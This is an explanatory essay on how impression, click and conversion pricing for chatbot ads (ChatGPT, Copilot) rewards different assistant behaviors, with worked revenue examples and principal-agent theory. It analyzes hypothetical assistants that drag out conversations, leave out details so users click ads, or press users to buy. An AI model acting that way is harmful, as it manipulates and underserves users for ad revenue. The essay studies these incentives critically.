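# What impression, click and conversion pricing reward when ads run in a chatbot

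## How ads are sold beside a chatbot's answers

Advertising pays for much of the free web. Advertisers pay to show ads to the users of a product, called the ad host. Search engines, news sites and social networks have long been the usual hosts, and conversational assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot now host ads too. Among these assistants, ChatGPT has the fullest public record. Its maker, OpenAI, began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, with the announcement *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), and has since published a good deal about how it selects ads and what it charges for.

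### What an advertiser can pay for

The billing event is what the host charges for. An impression is one showing of an ad. A click is one click or tap on the ad. A conversion is the action the advertiser ultimately wants, such as a purchase or a sign-up, and it usually happens on the advertiser's site.

Take an ad that a host shows 1,000 times. Ten users click on it, which makes a click rate of 1%. One of those ten buys something, which makes a conversion rate of 10%. With invented prices, the common arrangements work out like this:

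- CPM (cost per mille) is the price of a thousand impressions. At a CPM of $30, the 1,000 impressions cost $30.
- CPC (cost per click) is the price of one click. At a CPC of $3, the ten clicks cost $30.
- CPA (cost per action) is the price of one conversion. At a CPA of $30, the one sale costs $30.
- oCPC (optimized cost per click) also charges by the click, but the host aims the ad at the users likeliest to convert. If ten clicks at $3 now bring two sales, the bill is still $30, and each sale has cost the advertiser $15.

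The four bills are equal only because of the numbers in the example. If nobody clicks, the host still collects $30 under CPM but nothing under the other three.

Under optimized cost per click (oCPC), the host charges for clicks (the billing event) while its software optimizes for sales (the optimization target).

### One ad, from the message to the invoice

OpenAI illustrated its launch announcement with a user planning a potluck. A sponsored listing for an enchilada kit from a shop called Heirloom Groceries appears under ChatGPT's tips. This section uses the same ad, with made-up bids, to follow the process from start to finish.

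An ad can run only if both the user and the topic qualify. OpenAI limited the test to logged-in adults on the Free tier and the low-cost Go tier. Plus and Pro subscribers see no ads, and neither do organizations on its business and education plans. OpenAI also excludes accounts if the holder says they are under 18 or its software predicts that they are. A Free user can turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. At launch, OpenAI ruled out ads near sensitive or regulated subjects such as health, mental health and politics. A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it, and an ad-eligible turn is one on which the host's rules allow an ad. A question about a potluck from an adult on the Free tier would be eligible.

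Passing does not mean that an ad appears. *CHO-BENCH* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) describes a dataset that Lurie and colleagues collected in the US market, which contains 3,602 ad observations from 127,801 ChatGPT conversations, or fewer than three per hundred. A different mix of questions would give a different ratio, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often ordinary users see an ad.

Next the system looks for ads that suit the conversation. An advertiser on ChatGPT writes context hints, whereas on a search engine it would buy keywords. A hint is a short description of what the advertiser offers, who might want it and when. Heirloom Groceries might write that its kits suit people cooking for a group. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a practitioner's guide, gives a limit of 280 characters per hint. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, the system draws on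 these hints, the ad's text, its landing page and the current conversation. If the user has ad personalization on, it also draws on signals from the rest of that person's ChatGPT use. A hint does not guarantee that the ad will run in any particular conversation.

In October 2026, OpenAI described in more detail how it selects ads. According to EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its content, and uses them to find ads that might match. A language model trained for the job then interprets the chat and proposes candidate ads. Separate checks cover eligibility, relevance and engagement, and further filters apply the advertiser's targeting, OpenAI's policies and each campaign's budget limits. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's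 LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes the model as an orchestrator that infers the user's intent from several turns and runs the auction. EconoTimes reports that an auction tool, not the model, determines placement and price, which is consistent with Osmundson's account if the model calls the tool.

Advertisers cannot view the queries that OpenAI's system writes, and OpenAI has no plans for reports on individual prompts, according to a November report, *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026). A grocer, for example, can find out how many clicks it bought but not which conversations they came from.

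Zhang and colleagues reproduce a real case in which a user asked ChatGPT how to build muscle and was shown an ad for high-protein meals from HelloFresh, a meal-kit company. The question did not mention food, but ChatGPT's answer discussed protein intake, and they point to that passage as the link to the ad. One example cannot establish that the ad system relied on the answer's wording, since muscle and protein are closely associated anyway, but it does show that a question that isn't about shopping can still carry an ad. The same paper tested whether better hints help an ad win these less obvious matches, using five datasets and four ranking models as stand-ins for OpenAI's own. Adding hints moved an ad up by roughly half a place to just over one place on average.

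The remaining candidates enter what OpenAI calls a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". Suppose relevance plays no part, and a cookware brand bids $5 for a click while Heirloom Groceries bids $3. The cookware brand wins with the higher bid but pays the runner-up's bid of $3 (in practice perhaps a cent more).

The rule gives a bidder no reason to bid more or less than a click is worth to it. Say a click is worth $5 to the cookware brand. If the brand bid $4, it would pay the same for the clicks it won, because the rival's bid sets the price, but it would lose the click whenever a rival bid between $4 and $5. If it bid $6, the only extra clicks it won would cost more than $5. This reasoning applies to a sale with one winner. Over the summer OpenAI began testing placements that several advertisers share, according to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*.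 The reasoning applies to those placements only if the host sets each winner's price in the right way.

Relevance weighting can let a lower bid win. OpenAI names the type of auction on its help page but doesn't give a formula. In the usual form, the host multiplies each bid by a score for how well the ad fits the conversation, then ranks the ads by the result. If the cookware ad scores 0.5 for the potluck conversation and the enchilada kit scores 1, the cookware ad's $5 bid counts as 2.5 and the kit's $3 bid counts as 3, so Heirloom Groceries wins. It pays $2.50, the lowest bid that would have tied with the cookware ad. For real campaigns priced by the click, OpenAI recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5.

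The user then sees a card labeled as sponsored below ChatGPT's answer. It shows the advertiser's name and logo, a title, a line or two of description and an image, and links to the advertiser's page. A separate model writes a neutral introduction for the placement, EconoTimes reported, and the ad services run on different models and code from those that generate the reply. OpenAI says that ads do not influence the answers. The separation prevents a slow or broken ad service from holding up a reply, but it does not determine how OpenAI trains the answering model.

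In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was testing ads that fill the processing time between prompts, rather than waiting for the end of an answer (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*). The pictures in OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) show a new visual format on screen while ChatGPT generates an image. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents in September. Clicking one of these ads opens a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors, rather than a web page.

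If the potluck planner clicks on the ad for the enchilada kit, Heirloom Groceries owes OpenAI $2.50. If the planner only glances at the ad, Heirloom owes nothing, because it chose to pay by the click. OpenAI charges advertisers after it delivers the ads, according to *Billing & Payment*, another of its help pages. When an advertiser that pays by card reaches a threshold, such as $25 (ten clicks at $2.50), OpenAI charges the card and issues an invoice. Any remaining balance is due at the end of the month. Heirloom owes the same amount whether or not the planner buys the kit, and OpenAI does not treat lower sales than expected as grounds for a refund.

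### From impressions to clicks to conversions

OpenAI was somewhat reluctant to sell ads. As late as October 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising "a last resort for us as a business model". Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026) quoted the remark when the ads appeared.

In the first phase, advertisers could buy ads only by the thousand impressions. On May 5, 2026, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) introduced cost-per-click (CPC) bidding and a self-service Ads Manager where businesses could sign up and buy ads directly. The trade site thekeyword.co reported that OpenAI lowered the minimum spend to $50,000 when CPC arrived and removed it once Ads Manager opened to all US advertisers that month. OpenAI had also recently launched two measurement tools, a pixel (a piece of code on the advertiser's website) and a Conversions API (a direct data link). Advertisers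 can use either one to tell OpenAI that someone who saw or clicked an ad went on to buy. OpenAI needs these reports to aim ads at likely buyers.

OpenAI then told advertisers that conversion-optimized campaigns would begin rolling out in early June, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Betas Conversion Campaigns*. By July, MarTech's *ChatGPT Ads adds conversion bidding and stronger measurement* described oCPC as the biggest addition in a larger update. On August 31, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at an annualized run rate of $1 billion, which is the current pace extended over a year. With more than a billion people using ChatGPT each week, that comes to less than a dollar per weekly user per year. OpenAI also said that most campaigns by then used CPC or "outcome-optimized" bidding, though a smaller number of large CPM campaigns could still bring in a good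 part of the revenue.

By November an advertiser had four arrangements to choose from:

| Campaign objective | What the advertiser bids | Billing event | Optimization target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views (CPM) | Price per 1,000 impressions | Impression | Reach |
| Clicks (CPC) | Price per click | Valid click | Clicks |
| Conversions, click billing (oCPC) | Price per conversion | Valid click | Conversions that follow a click |
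| Conversions, impression billing (oCPM) | Price per conversion | Impression | Conversions that follow a click or a view |

In the lower two rows, the advertiser names a price per conversion but pays for something else. OpenAI's developer guide, *Conversion-Optimized Campaigns*, uses the example of a $100 CPA bid. The system estimates how likely a given user is to convert and uses that estimate to calculate an auction bid. In the simplest calculation, if the system estimates that 3% of clicks will lead to a sale, a $100 bid per sale supports a bid of $3 per click. If only 2% of clicks lead to a sale, an advertiser that pays the full $3 per click spends $150 per sale, and OpenAI keeps all of it. OpenAI tells developers to treat the CPA bid as an input to the optimization, not as a charge.

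The last row is the newest. In September the developer guide still described conversion campaigns as billed by click. OpenAI's later help page, *Conversion-optimized Campaigns*, adds impression billing and recommends it, warning that choosing clicks "will lower your conversions" because someone may see an ad, come back later and buy without ever clicking. An advertiser that wants sales can therefore now pay for views, as ChatGPT's first advertisers did in February.

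Ordinary advertisers could not buy ChatGPT ads billed per conversion (CPA) in late 2026. OpenAI's billing rules state, "Ads are not billed per conversion." Trade reports from around June suggested otherwise. Thekeyword.co described a CPA pilot with selected advertisers in which OpenAI would absorb the cost of ads that did not convert, but noted that OpenAI had not confirmed it. MediaPost wrote that some people had described the coming conversion campaigns as a way to pay only on a purchase. The campaigns OpenAI then released bill by the click or the impression, so at least some of these accounts probably confused what the campaigns optimize for with what advertisers pay for. A private CPA pilot may have existed, or may still exist.

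### Other assistants

As of August 2026, Google and Microsoft fill the ad space in their assistants from campaigns that advertisers already run with them, according to *LLM Ads Explained*. A shop can appear in AI Mode, the conversational form of Google Search, or in Microsoft's Copilot without having set out to buy a chatbot ad. It presumably pays on the terms of its existing campaign, which in search advertising most often means by the click. Perplexity, an AI search engine, has given up ads. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, ran a Super Bowl commercial against ads in AI products and presented Claude as an alternative without them. Localogy read the commercial as a swipe at OpenAI.

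## What it means for a price to reward a behavior

Suppose ChatGPT ends its answers to the potluck planner by offering to write a shopping list, and the planner usually accepts. Each acceptance adds a turn, and some of those turns carry an ad. If advertisers pay by the impression, OpenAI earns more from this planner than it would if ChatGPT stopped at the menu. The difference is an indirect reward, meaning extra revenue that a behavior brings the host, whether or not anyone intended it or trained for it. It is indirect because advertisers pay for the impressions, not for the offers that lead to them.

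A host could measure an indirect reward by running two versions of the assistant that differ only in the behavior and comparing their revenue. The difference would not show why the company built the assistant that way, how the model came to behave that way, or whether the user is better off.

### Intention, training and harm

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out the company's principles for advertising in January, a few weeks before the first ads ran. Two of them are that OpenAI does not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and that it puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue. Even if OpenAI is sincere, longer conversations will still bring in more money when advertisers pay by the impression. The principles describe how the company intends to respond to that reward. To remove it, OpenAI would have to change how it prices ads or the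 rules on where they run, for example by allowing only one ad per conversation.

A model can also learn a profitable habit for reasons unrelated to advertising. If human raters liked answers that ended with an offer of more help, the model could have learned to make such offers before it carried ads, and the extra revenue would be incidental. Software that picks the ads can also increase revenue without being trained to do so. *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that chooses ads for conversations with an assistant. Its choices were scored in training for relevance and variety, not revenue, but the system raised revenue per mille by 22% in a live A/B test.

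A price can also reward behavior that helps users. An assistant that asks how many guests are coming can give a better answer and also attract a better-matched ad. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) model this possibility in *Monetizing Intelligence*. A single company chooses the quality of its answers, the amount of advertising and the subscription price. Better answers make the ads more valuable, while ads make the answers less useful. In the model, ad revenue can pay for useful service to people who would get none from a company that sold only subscriptions. But users on plans with some ads get worse service than they would without advertising, and because those plans are now a weaker alternative, the company can charge ad-free subscribers more for the same product. Ji and colleagues assume the link between better answers and ad revenue, citing what Google and Microsoft have published about how they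 match ads. Their result therefore shows that a reward for quality could help some users, but not how large that reward is in practice.

### What the advertiser pays for and what the software pursues

The behavior a price rewards can differ from the event being billed. Under optimized cost per click (oCPC), for example, the host charges for clicks while its software optimizes for sales.

On Facebook, the billing event and the optimization target are separate settings. Facebook's *Bidding Overview*, a guide for developers, gives the example of two campaigns to promote an app, both billed by the impression. About $10 buys 1,000 daily unique views when the optimization target is reach, but one install when the target is installs. According to an older Facebook page, the company ignores the billing event when it decides who sees an ad, except that the billing event can affect how fast a limited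 budget runs out.

Hosts have a practical reason to charge for clicks even when they optimize for sales, because they rely on advertisers to report sales. Under cost per action (CPA), an advertiser that hides half its sales halves its bill. Under optimized cost per click (oCPC), hiding sales lowers the conversion rate that the host predicts, which lowers the advertiser's bid and loses it auctions it wanted to win. *Optimized Cost Per Click in Online Advertising* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2024) concludes that oCPC gives advertisers a reason to report accurately, while CPA does not.

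The optimization target can still affect what the host earns. At a conversion rate of 5%, a bid of $60 per sale supports a bid of $3 per click. If a change in the assistant's behavior doubles the rate, and the system's estimate of the rate doubles too, the same $60 supports a bid of $6. The runner-up's bid sets the price, but a behavior that raises every advertiser's conversion rate raises that bid too. A host that bills only for clicks can therefore earn more when the assistant makes sales more likely. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong recommend that ad platforms in general put less effort into predicting conversion rates and more into raising them.

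When a curious user clicks an ad but never buys, the chatbot's operator earns the same amount that day under cost-per-click (CPC) and optimized cost-per-click (oCPC) pricing. Under oCPC, though, the system also uses that click to predict that similar clicks will seldom lead to sales, so it lowers later bids. The two schemes can therefore reward different behavior over time even when they produce identical invoices.

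### What a conversation earns

The host's gain from one conversation depends on the price in use:

- Under CPM, it is E × CPM/1,000 − c × T + V.
- Under CPC, it is E × k × CPC − c × T + V.
- Under CPA, it is E × k × v × CPA − c × T + V.

E is the number of ads shown, k is the click rate, and v is the conversion rate. T is the number of turns, and c is the host's cost of serving one turn. V is the value to the host of the user returning another day.

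The first term divided by E is the revenue per impression. Auctions use a prediction of it, the expected revenue per impression, to compare ads with different kinds of bids. In an example from Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, the host expects 30% of impressions to lead to a click and 20% of those clicks to lead to a sale. A bid of 100 per sale is then worth 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6 per impression. A bid of 10 per click is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the advertiser bidding per sale wins.

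V is the hardest term to estimate because it depends on what people do weeks later. In *Online Advertisements with LLMs*, Feizi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) consider ads that a model writes into its answer. They suggest scoring each ad on predicted user satisfaction as well as bid and click rate, because a host that wants long-term revenue has to keep its users. They leave open how much weight satisfaction should get. A host that gives satisfaction too little weight will overrate any behavior that earns money now but annoys users.

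The serving cost, c, is simpler, although a single figure per turn leaves out some variation. Ji and colleagues assume that each further improvement in quality costs more than the last, so a host that uses more computation to improve its answers has a higher c.

The number of ads can itself be broken down:

E = T × e × f × n

Here e is the share of turns that are eligible for ads, f is the share of eligible turns for which the system finds an ad worth showing, and n is the number of ads on each of those turns. Ad coverage is e × f. If a conversation has four turns, half of them are eligible, and the system fills half of those with one ad each, then E is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.

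An assistant can raise E by adding turns or by changing what it writes in existing ones. In the Microsoft system, a component called the Opportunity Gate determines whether a turn is suitable for ads. It allows them when the user is planning a purchase or the assistant's reply has brought up concrete options, and blocks them in sensitive or purely informational contexts. A reply that names products can therefore make an otherwise ineligible turn eligible, but it doesn't always do so. In one example from Zuo and colleagues, a user asked for a child-friendly camping resort with cabins and air conditioning, and the assistant recommended specific campgrounds with links. Human reviewers still labeled the turn as information-seeking and unsuitable for ads. Part of the gate's training also discourages ads, because it deducts two points for showing an ad where the reviewers would not, but only one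 for missing an opportunity.

The host can also raise E without changing the assistant. The Microsoft system picks three ads for each turn that passes the gate. Schoon reported ads that appear during ChatGPT's processing time, and these add a place for an ad without adding a turn.

But more ads don't bring in proportionally more money. In the same A/B test, Microsoft's revenue per mille rose 22% while ad coverage rose 74%. If the "mille" is a thousand turns, the average turn with an ad earned about 30% less than before (1.22 ÷ 1.74 ≈ 0.70). That would make sense if the old system had already put ads on the most valuable turns. If the "mille" is a thousand impressions, the extra ads were worth more than the old ones, which seems less likely.

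### Six assistants and one request

This example uses invented numbers to compare behaviors. Six assistants receive the same request for help with a potluck. Advertisers pay $30 per thousand impressions, $3 per click or $60 per sale, and each turn costs the host 0.2 cents to serve.

| Assistant | What it does | Turns | Ads | Click rate | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Gives a menu, answers follow-up questions and stops | 4 | 1 | 1% | 5% |
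| Prolonging | Spreads the same help over more turns | 8 | 2 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Topic-adding | Finishes the menu, then brings up drinks and tableware | 8 | 2 | 1% | 5% |
| Click-seeking | Leaves out details that an ad seems to offer | 4 | 2 | 2% | 1.25% |
| Clarifying | First asks about guests, diets and cooking time | 6 | 1 | 2% | 10% |
| Pressing | Urges the planner to buy now | 4 | 1 | 2% | 10% |

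The brief assistant is the baseline, and the prices make its ad revenue the same in all three cases:

- CPM: 1 × $30/1,000 = 3 cents
- CPC: 1 × 1% × $3 = 3 cents
- CPA: 1 × 1% × 5% × $60 = 3 cents

Its four turns cost 0.8 cents to serve, which leaves 2.2 cents plus V. If another assistant earns more than 3 cents from ads under one price and less than 3 cents under another, the difference comes from how its behavior affects the billing event, not from one price paying more overall.

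The clarifying and pressing assistants have identical ad figures, so the host earns the same ad revenue from both under each type of pricing. The clarifying assistant costs 0.4 cents more to serve because it takes two extra turns, so a host that considered only money from the current conversation would slightly prefer the assistant that pressures people. Any financial reason to prefer the clarifying assistant would have to come from V, which the case holds equal for all six assistants. The case also holds prices fixed, although real advertisers would adjust their bids.

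The click figures are plausible. *ChatGPT Ad CTR Topped 1% In 4 Markets, Not In The U.S* (Southern, 2026) reported click rates above 1% in four countries but not in the United States, so the baseline is somewhat generous for American users. Advertisers paid $3 to $22 per click (Osmundson, 2026, *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads, Advertisers Still Don’t Know What 'Good' Looks*), though one account paid only $1.72 (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*).

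### From a price to a changed assistant

Suppose one of these behaviors turns out to be profitable. It doesn't follow that ChatGPT or Copilot will come to behave that way. The argument from a price to a behavior needs four premises:

1. The behavior raises the host's revenue.
2. The host can observe that it does.
3. Some decision at the host responds to the observation.
4. The response changes how the assistant behaves.

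The first premise fails if the extra turns are ineligible for ads or cost more than they bring in. It also fails over a longer period if advertisers lower their bids or users leave. Revenue here has to mean the whole formula, including V and the serving cost, because a behavior can raise ad income and still lose money.

The smaller the effect, the more data the host needs to observe it. A common rule of thumb for experiments is that the number of impressions needed in each group is about 16 times the variance divided by the square of the difference the host hopes to detect. To notice a click rate rising from 1% to 1.1%, a host needs about 160,000 impressions per group. Sales are rarer than clicks, so they require more. With the brief assistant's figures, one impression in 2,000 leads to a sale, and noticing a 10% rise takes about 3.2 million impressions per group. At three ads per hundred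 conversations, that is more than 100 million conversations per group. A service with a billion weekly users can run such a test, but a small one can't. Even a large host will struggle to measure the effect if advertisers don't report their sales, or if the damage is that users gradually leave over a year.

The third premise can hold even if nobody wants the behavior. A product team might test two versions of an assistant and keep the one that earns more, without learning that it earns more because it asks more follow-up questions. A rule that keeps revenue out of decisions about the assistant would make this premise false. OpenAI's principle about time spent is a similar but narrower promise, since a team could ignore time spent and still choose the version with the higher revenue.

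The fourth premise fails if the host responds by changing something other than the assistant. Zuo and colleagues got their revenue gain by training the software that selects the ads. Improving a poor ad system may well be easier than changing the assistant, and it carries less risk of annoying users. OpenAI keeps its ad services separate from the answering model, but managers could still choose between two versions of that model by how much each earns.

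All four premises have to hold. Someone who gives each one an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together about a 41% chance. The behavior could still appear if a premise is false, because it could have another cause, such as the preferences of human raters. Frequent follow-up questions from an assistant are therefore weak evidence that ads shaped it.

### Why effort moves to the part that pays

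Principal-agent theory supports the third and fourth premises. This branch of economics studies how one party (the principal) can pay another (the agent) to act on its behalf when the principal can't fully observe the agent's work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an agent with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the tests.

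In the model, the agent divides its effort between tasks, and effort spent on one can make effort on another more costly. If the measured task involves no luck and the principal can't measure the other task at all, the best bonus for a unit of measured effort is:

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d

B₁ is the value to the principal of one more unit of measured effort, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured effort, and d is the unmeasured effort the agent gives up for each unit it adds to the measured task. Suppose an extra hour on tested skills is worth $10 to the school, an hour on everything else is worth $15, and each extra hour on tested skills takes 0.8 hours from the rest. The formula gives 10 − 15 × 0.8 = −2, so the school should pay no bonus for scores, even though it values higher scores.

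Their first proposition is about a builder remodeling a home. The homeowner can measure whether the job is done on time but not the builder's care or helpful advice, and without care the job is worth nothing. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for a flat fee and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and care, so the homeowner can ask for both. With any bonus for speed, however small, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on care, so the builder stops spending time on care. The best contract is therefore a flat fee with no bonus.

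In an ad-funded assistant, the advertiser acts as the principal and the host as the agent. Impressions, clicks and conversions are the measured tasks, while the usefulness of the answer is largely unmeasured. Unlike the homeowner, who wants both speed and care and so has a reason to give up the bonus, an advertiser has little stake in whether ChatGPT's menu is any good. The user does have a stake, but is not a party to the contract. The closest equivalent to the flat fee is a monthly subscription, which brings in the same amount whether conversations are long or short.

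The result also depends on the tasks competing with each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if effort on the measured task makes the other task easier, d is negative and the case for a bonus gets stronger. For example, an assistant that asks about the guests' diets can improve both the menu and the ad. But if it leaves out the cooking time so that the planner will click on an ad, its answer is incomplete. A single billing event can therefore reward some behaviors that help users and others that don't.

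Holmstrom and Milgrom report that electronics firms that find it hard to measure what each salesperson sells tend to employ their own sales staff instead of using independent representatives, who typically work on commission. They also report that piece rates are fairly rare in factories, and that firms using them often check quality carefully. This evidence concerns people with limited time, whereas a software company can hire another team, so paying for clicks need not take engineers away from improving answers. Clicks and answer quality compete more directly within a single reply, because it can't both answer the question fully and leave part of it unanswered.

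The theory also suggests two remedies besides changing the pay. One is to restrict what the agent may do, as OpenAI does when it rules out ads near health and politics. The other is to give one worker the tasks that are easy to measure and another worker the rest. The first worker can then have strong incentives, because they have no hard-to-measure tasks to neglect. OpenAI's separation of ad selection from answering resembles this, with the ad side measured by revenue. The separation works only if the company doesn't also judge the answering side by revenue.

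## Payment per impression

Under CPM pricing, OpenAI bills advertisers for every impression, whether or not the user clicks. At the $30 per thousand impressions used in the potluck example, each impression costs 3 cents. If the price stays fixed, OpenAI can increase its ad revenue only by showing more ads.

A host can show one person more ads by making each conversation last more turns, getting the person to start more conversations, making more turns eligible for ads, or putting more ads on each turn.

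The figures below are for plain CPM. In conversion campaigns that OpenAI bills by the impression (oCPM), the bid depends on predicted sales, so an extra impression is worth little if the user is unlikely to buy.

### The six assistants under CPM

| Assistant | Turns | Ads | Ad revenue | Serving cost | Left over, before V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 4 | 1 | 3 cents | 0.8 cents | 2.2 cents |
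| Prolonging | 8 | 2 | 6 cents | 1.6 cents | 4.4 cents |
| Topic-adding | 8 | 2 | 6 cents | 1.6 cents | 4.4 cents |
| Click-seeking | 4 | 2 | 6 cents | 0.8 cents | 5.2 cents |
| Clarifying | 6 | 1 | 3 cents | 1.2 cents | 1.8 cents |
| Pressing | 4 | 1 | 3 cents | 0.8 cents | 2.2 cents |

The click-seeking assistant earns the most because the details it leaves out allow a relevant ad on a second turn, without requiring extra turns. Its clicks don't add to its earnings. The pressing assistant earns exactly what the brief one does, because urging someone to buy doesn't add an impression.

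The clarifying assistant does worst because its two extra turns carry no ad in the example. If one of them did, the assistant would earn 6 cents and keep 4.8. The tie between the prolonging and topic-adding assistants is also an assumption. In practice, a new topic such as tableware could attract new advertisers, while more talk about the menu might only bring back the ad for the enchilada kit.

### More turns

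Prolonging the potluck conversation adds four turns and one ad. The ad brings in 3 cents, so the extra turns are profitable only if each costs less than 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 cents to serve. Above that, the host makes more profit with the brief assistant.

If each turn costs 0.75 cents, the brief assistant also breaks even (3 − 4 × 0.75 = 0). Both assistants show one ad for every four turns, so they earn the same average revenue per turn. If turns cost more, the host loses money on every conversation, and more on the long ones.

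Later turns might carry ads less often than early ones, so the profit from an extra turn depends on the chance of an ad on that turn. If a turn costs 0.2 cents to serve and an ad earns 3 cents, at least one in 15 extra turns has to carry an ad for ad revenue to cover the serving cost.

OpenAI's prices for business customers give a rough idea of serving costs. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of output from its GPT-6.2 model, so a reply of 750 tokens, or around 550 words, costs the customer 0.75 cents. OpenAI presumably spends less than that to produce it, and it may use cheaper models for free users. The model also has to process the earlier conversation again on every turn, which at list prices adds 1 cent per 5,000 tokens, or 0.05 cents if OpenAI has cached them (saved the processed text from an earlier turn).

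The research firm eMarketer expects ChatGPT to earn 0.2 cents per query in 2026 and 4.1 cents by 2030, according to Digiday's *Why OpenAI's ad business is still a work in progress*. It attributes part of the increase to ad load, the number of ads users see. If a turn costs 0.2 cents to serve, the average extra turn would break even in 2026. At the 2030 rate, it would earn about 20 times its cost if that cost stayed the same.

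Subscribers who see no ads weaken the reward for prolonging conversations. With the potluck numbers, prolonging a conversation gains 2.2 cents if it can carry ads and loses 0.8 cents if it can't. If OpenAI gave everyone the same assistant, prolonging conversations would still make money overall unless ad-free conversations made up more than about 73% of the total.

An offer of more help can lead directly to another turn with ads. In an example from Zuo and colleagues, an assistant compared two SUVs at a user's request, then offered to break the comparison down by family use and towing. When the user accepted, the ad system searched for ads for each vehicle and chose three for the new turn. The breakdown may well have been useful, but the revenue under CPM would be the same even if it wasn't.

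Ad sellers have noticed the value of extra turns. Beet.TV (2024) reported that Microsoft's redesigned Copilot drew users into 10, 15 or even 20 interactions. Paul Longo, of Microsoft's advertising business, said that this "stickiness" created a new "conversational creative advertising canvas". His remark doesn't show that Microsoft lengthened conversations to sell ads.

People did not appear to use ChatGPT for longer during the months when OpenAI sold ads almost entirely by the impression. Digiday reported that, according to the app analytics firm Apptopia, daily time per active ChatGPT user fell from 25.2 to 20.6 minutes between March 2 and May 11, 2026. This is weak evidence, because minutes don't measure the number of turns and many of those users had probably seen few ads or none.

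Longer answers do not add impressions the way longer conversations do. OpenAI puts one ad unit below a ChatGPT response, so a 1,000-word answer carries no more ads than a 100-word one and costs more to generate. If anything, impression pricing gives OpenAI a slight reason to keep each reply short.

A longer answer could carry more ads under other formats. *LERA* (2026), a proposal for ad auctions in chatbots, includes a version that picks an ad for the next one or two sentences instead of the whole response. *LERA* also instructs the model to avoid product categories that have already come up, so a longer answer would carry more ads only if it covered new kinds of products.

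### More sessions

A user who comes back tomorrow brings new impressions, which the revenue formula counts in V. The host keeps 2.2 cents per conversation with the brief assistant and 4.4 cents with the prolonging one, so the brief assistant earns more in the long run if its users hold more than twice as many conversations. For example, if one person uses the brief assistant ten times a month because it is quick, and another uses the prolonging one only four times because it is tedious, the host keeps 22 cents from the first person and 17.6 cents from the second.

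Impression pricing can therefore favor short conversations if users dislike wasted time enough. But the host sees the extra ads from longer conversations in the same day's figures, while it may take months to see that people are returning less often. Video platforms faced a similar problem with watch time.

OpenAI also influences the number of turns by setting a lower message limit for Free users who turn ads off. When they reach it, they may see a banner offering a paid plan or a return to ads. The lower limit gives more turns to users whose turns can earn money and caps what OpenAI spends on the rest, without changing how ChatGPT talks.

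### More eligible turns

Making an existing turn eligible for an ad costs less than adding a turn, and it may have a larger effect. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026), an analysis for SE Ranking, which sells search-monitoring software, found ads on 25.94% of 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States. At a $30 CPM, those ads would earn an average of 0.78 cents per prompt. The broader dataset from Lurie and colleagues contained fewer than three ads per hundred conversations, which would earn less than 0.1 cents per conversation at the same price.

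The two datasets differ in more than subject, and people who ask about running shoes differ from people whom an assistant has steered toward them. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a turn about buying something is worth more to a host than several ordinary turns. Under CPM, a host may therefore be more tempted to steer conversations toward purchases than to prolong them.

Zuo and colleagues describe AdsWorldEngine, Microsoft's system for Copilot, in which the assistant's answer can affect eligibility. Its Opportunity Gate first applies fixed rules that enforce requirements such as policy and privacy. A trained model then assesses whether an ad would help, using the user's message, the earlier conversation and the assistant's reply.

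Suppose someone asks how to feed twelve people cheaply. If the assistant explains how to plan portions, the gate should block ads because the turn is informational, but it may allow ads if the assistant instead names three meal kits.

To train the gate, Microsoft collected 30,000 conversations that human reviewers had labeled as suitable or unsuitable for ads. GPT-5 wrote an explanation for each label, and the team discarded cases where the explanation contradicted the label or the guidelines, which left 27,000. The final stage of training scored the gate's decisions like this:

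| Reviewers' label | Gate allows ads | Gate blocks ads |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | +1 | −1 |
| Unsuitable | −2 | +1 |

Let p be the chance that reviewers would call a turn suitable. Allowing ads scores p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 on average, and blocking them scores −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p. The two are equal at p = 0.6, so the best policy is to allow ads only when the chance is above 60%. The threshold would be 50% if both mistakes carried a 1-point penalty, so the 2-point penalty for allowing ads on an unsuitable turn favors the user only slightly.

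The usual form of the training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), would have removed even this difference. GRPO has a model answer the same case several times and compares each score with the group's average. It normally divides the result by the spread of the scores, which cancels out the size of the penalty. Microsoft left out the division so that worse mistakes would still count for more.

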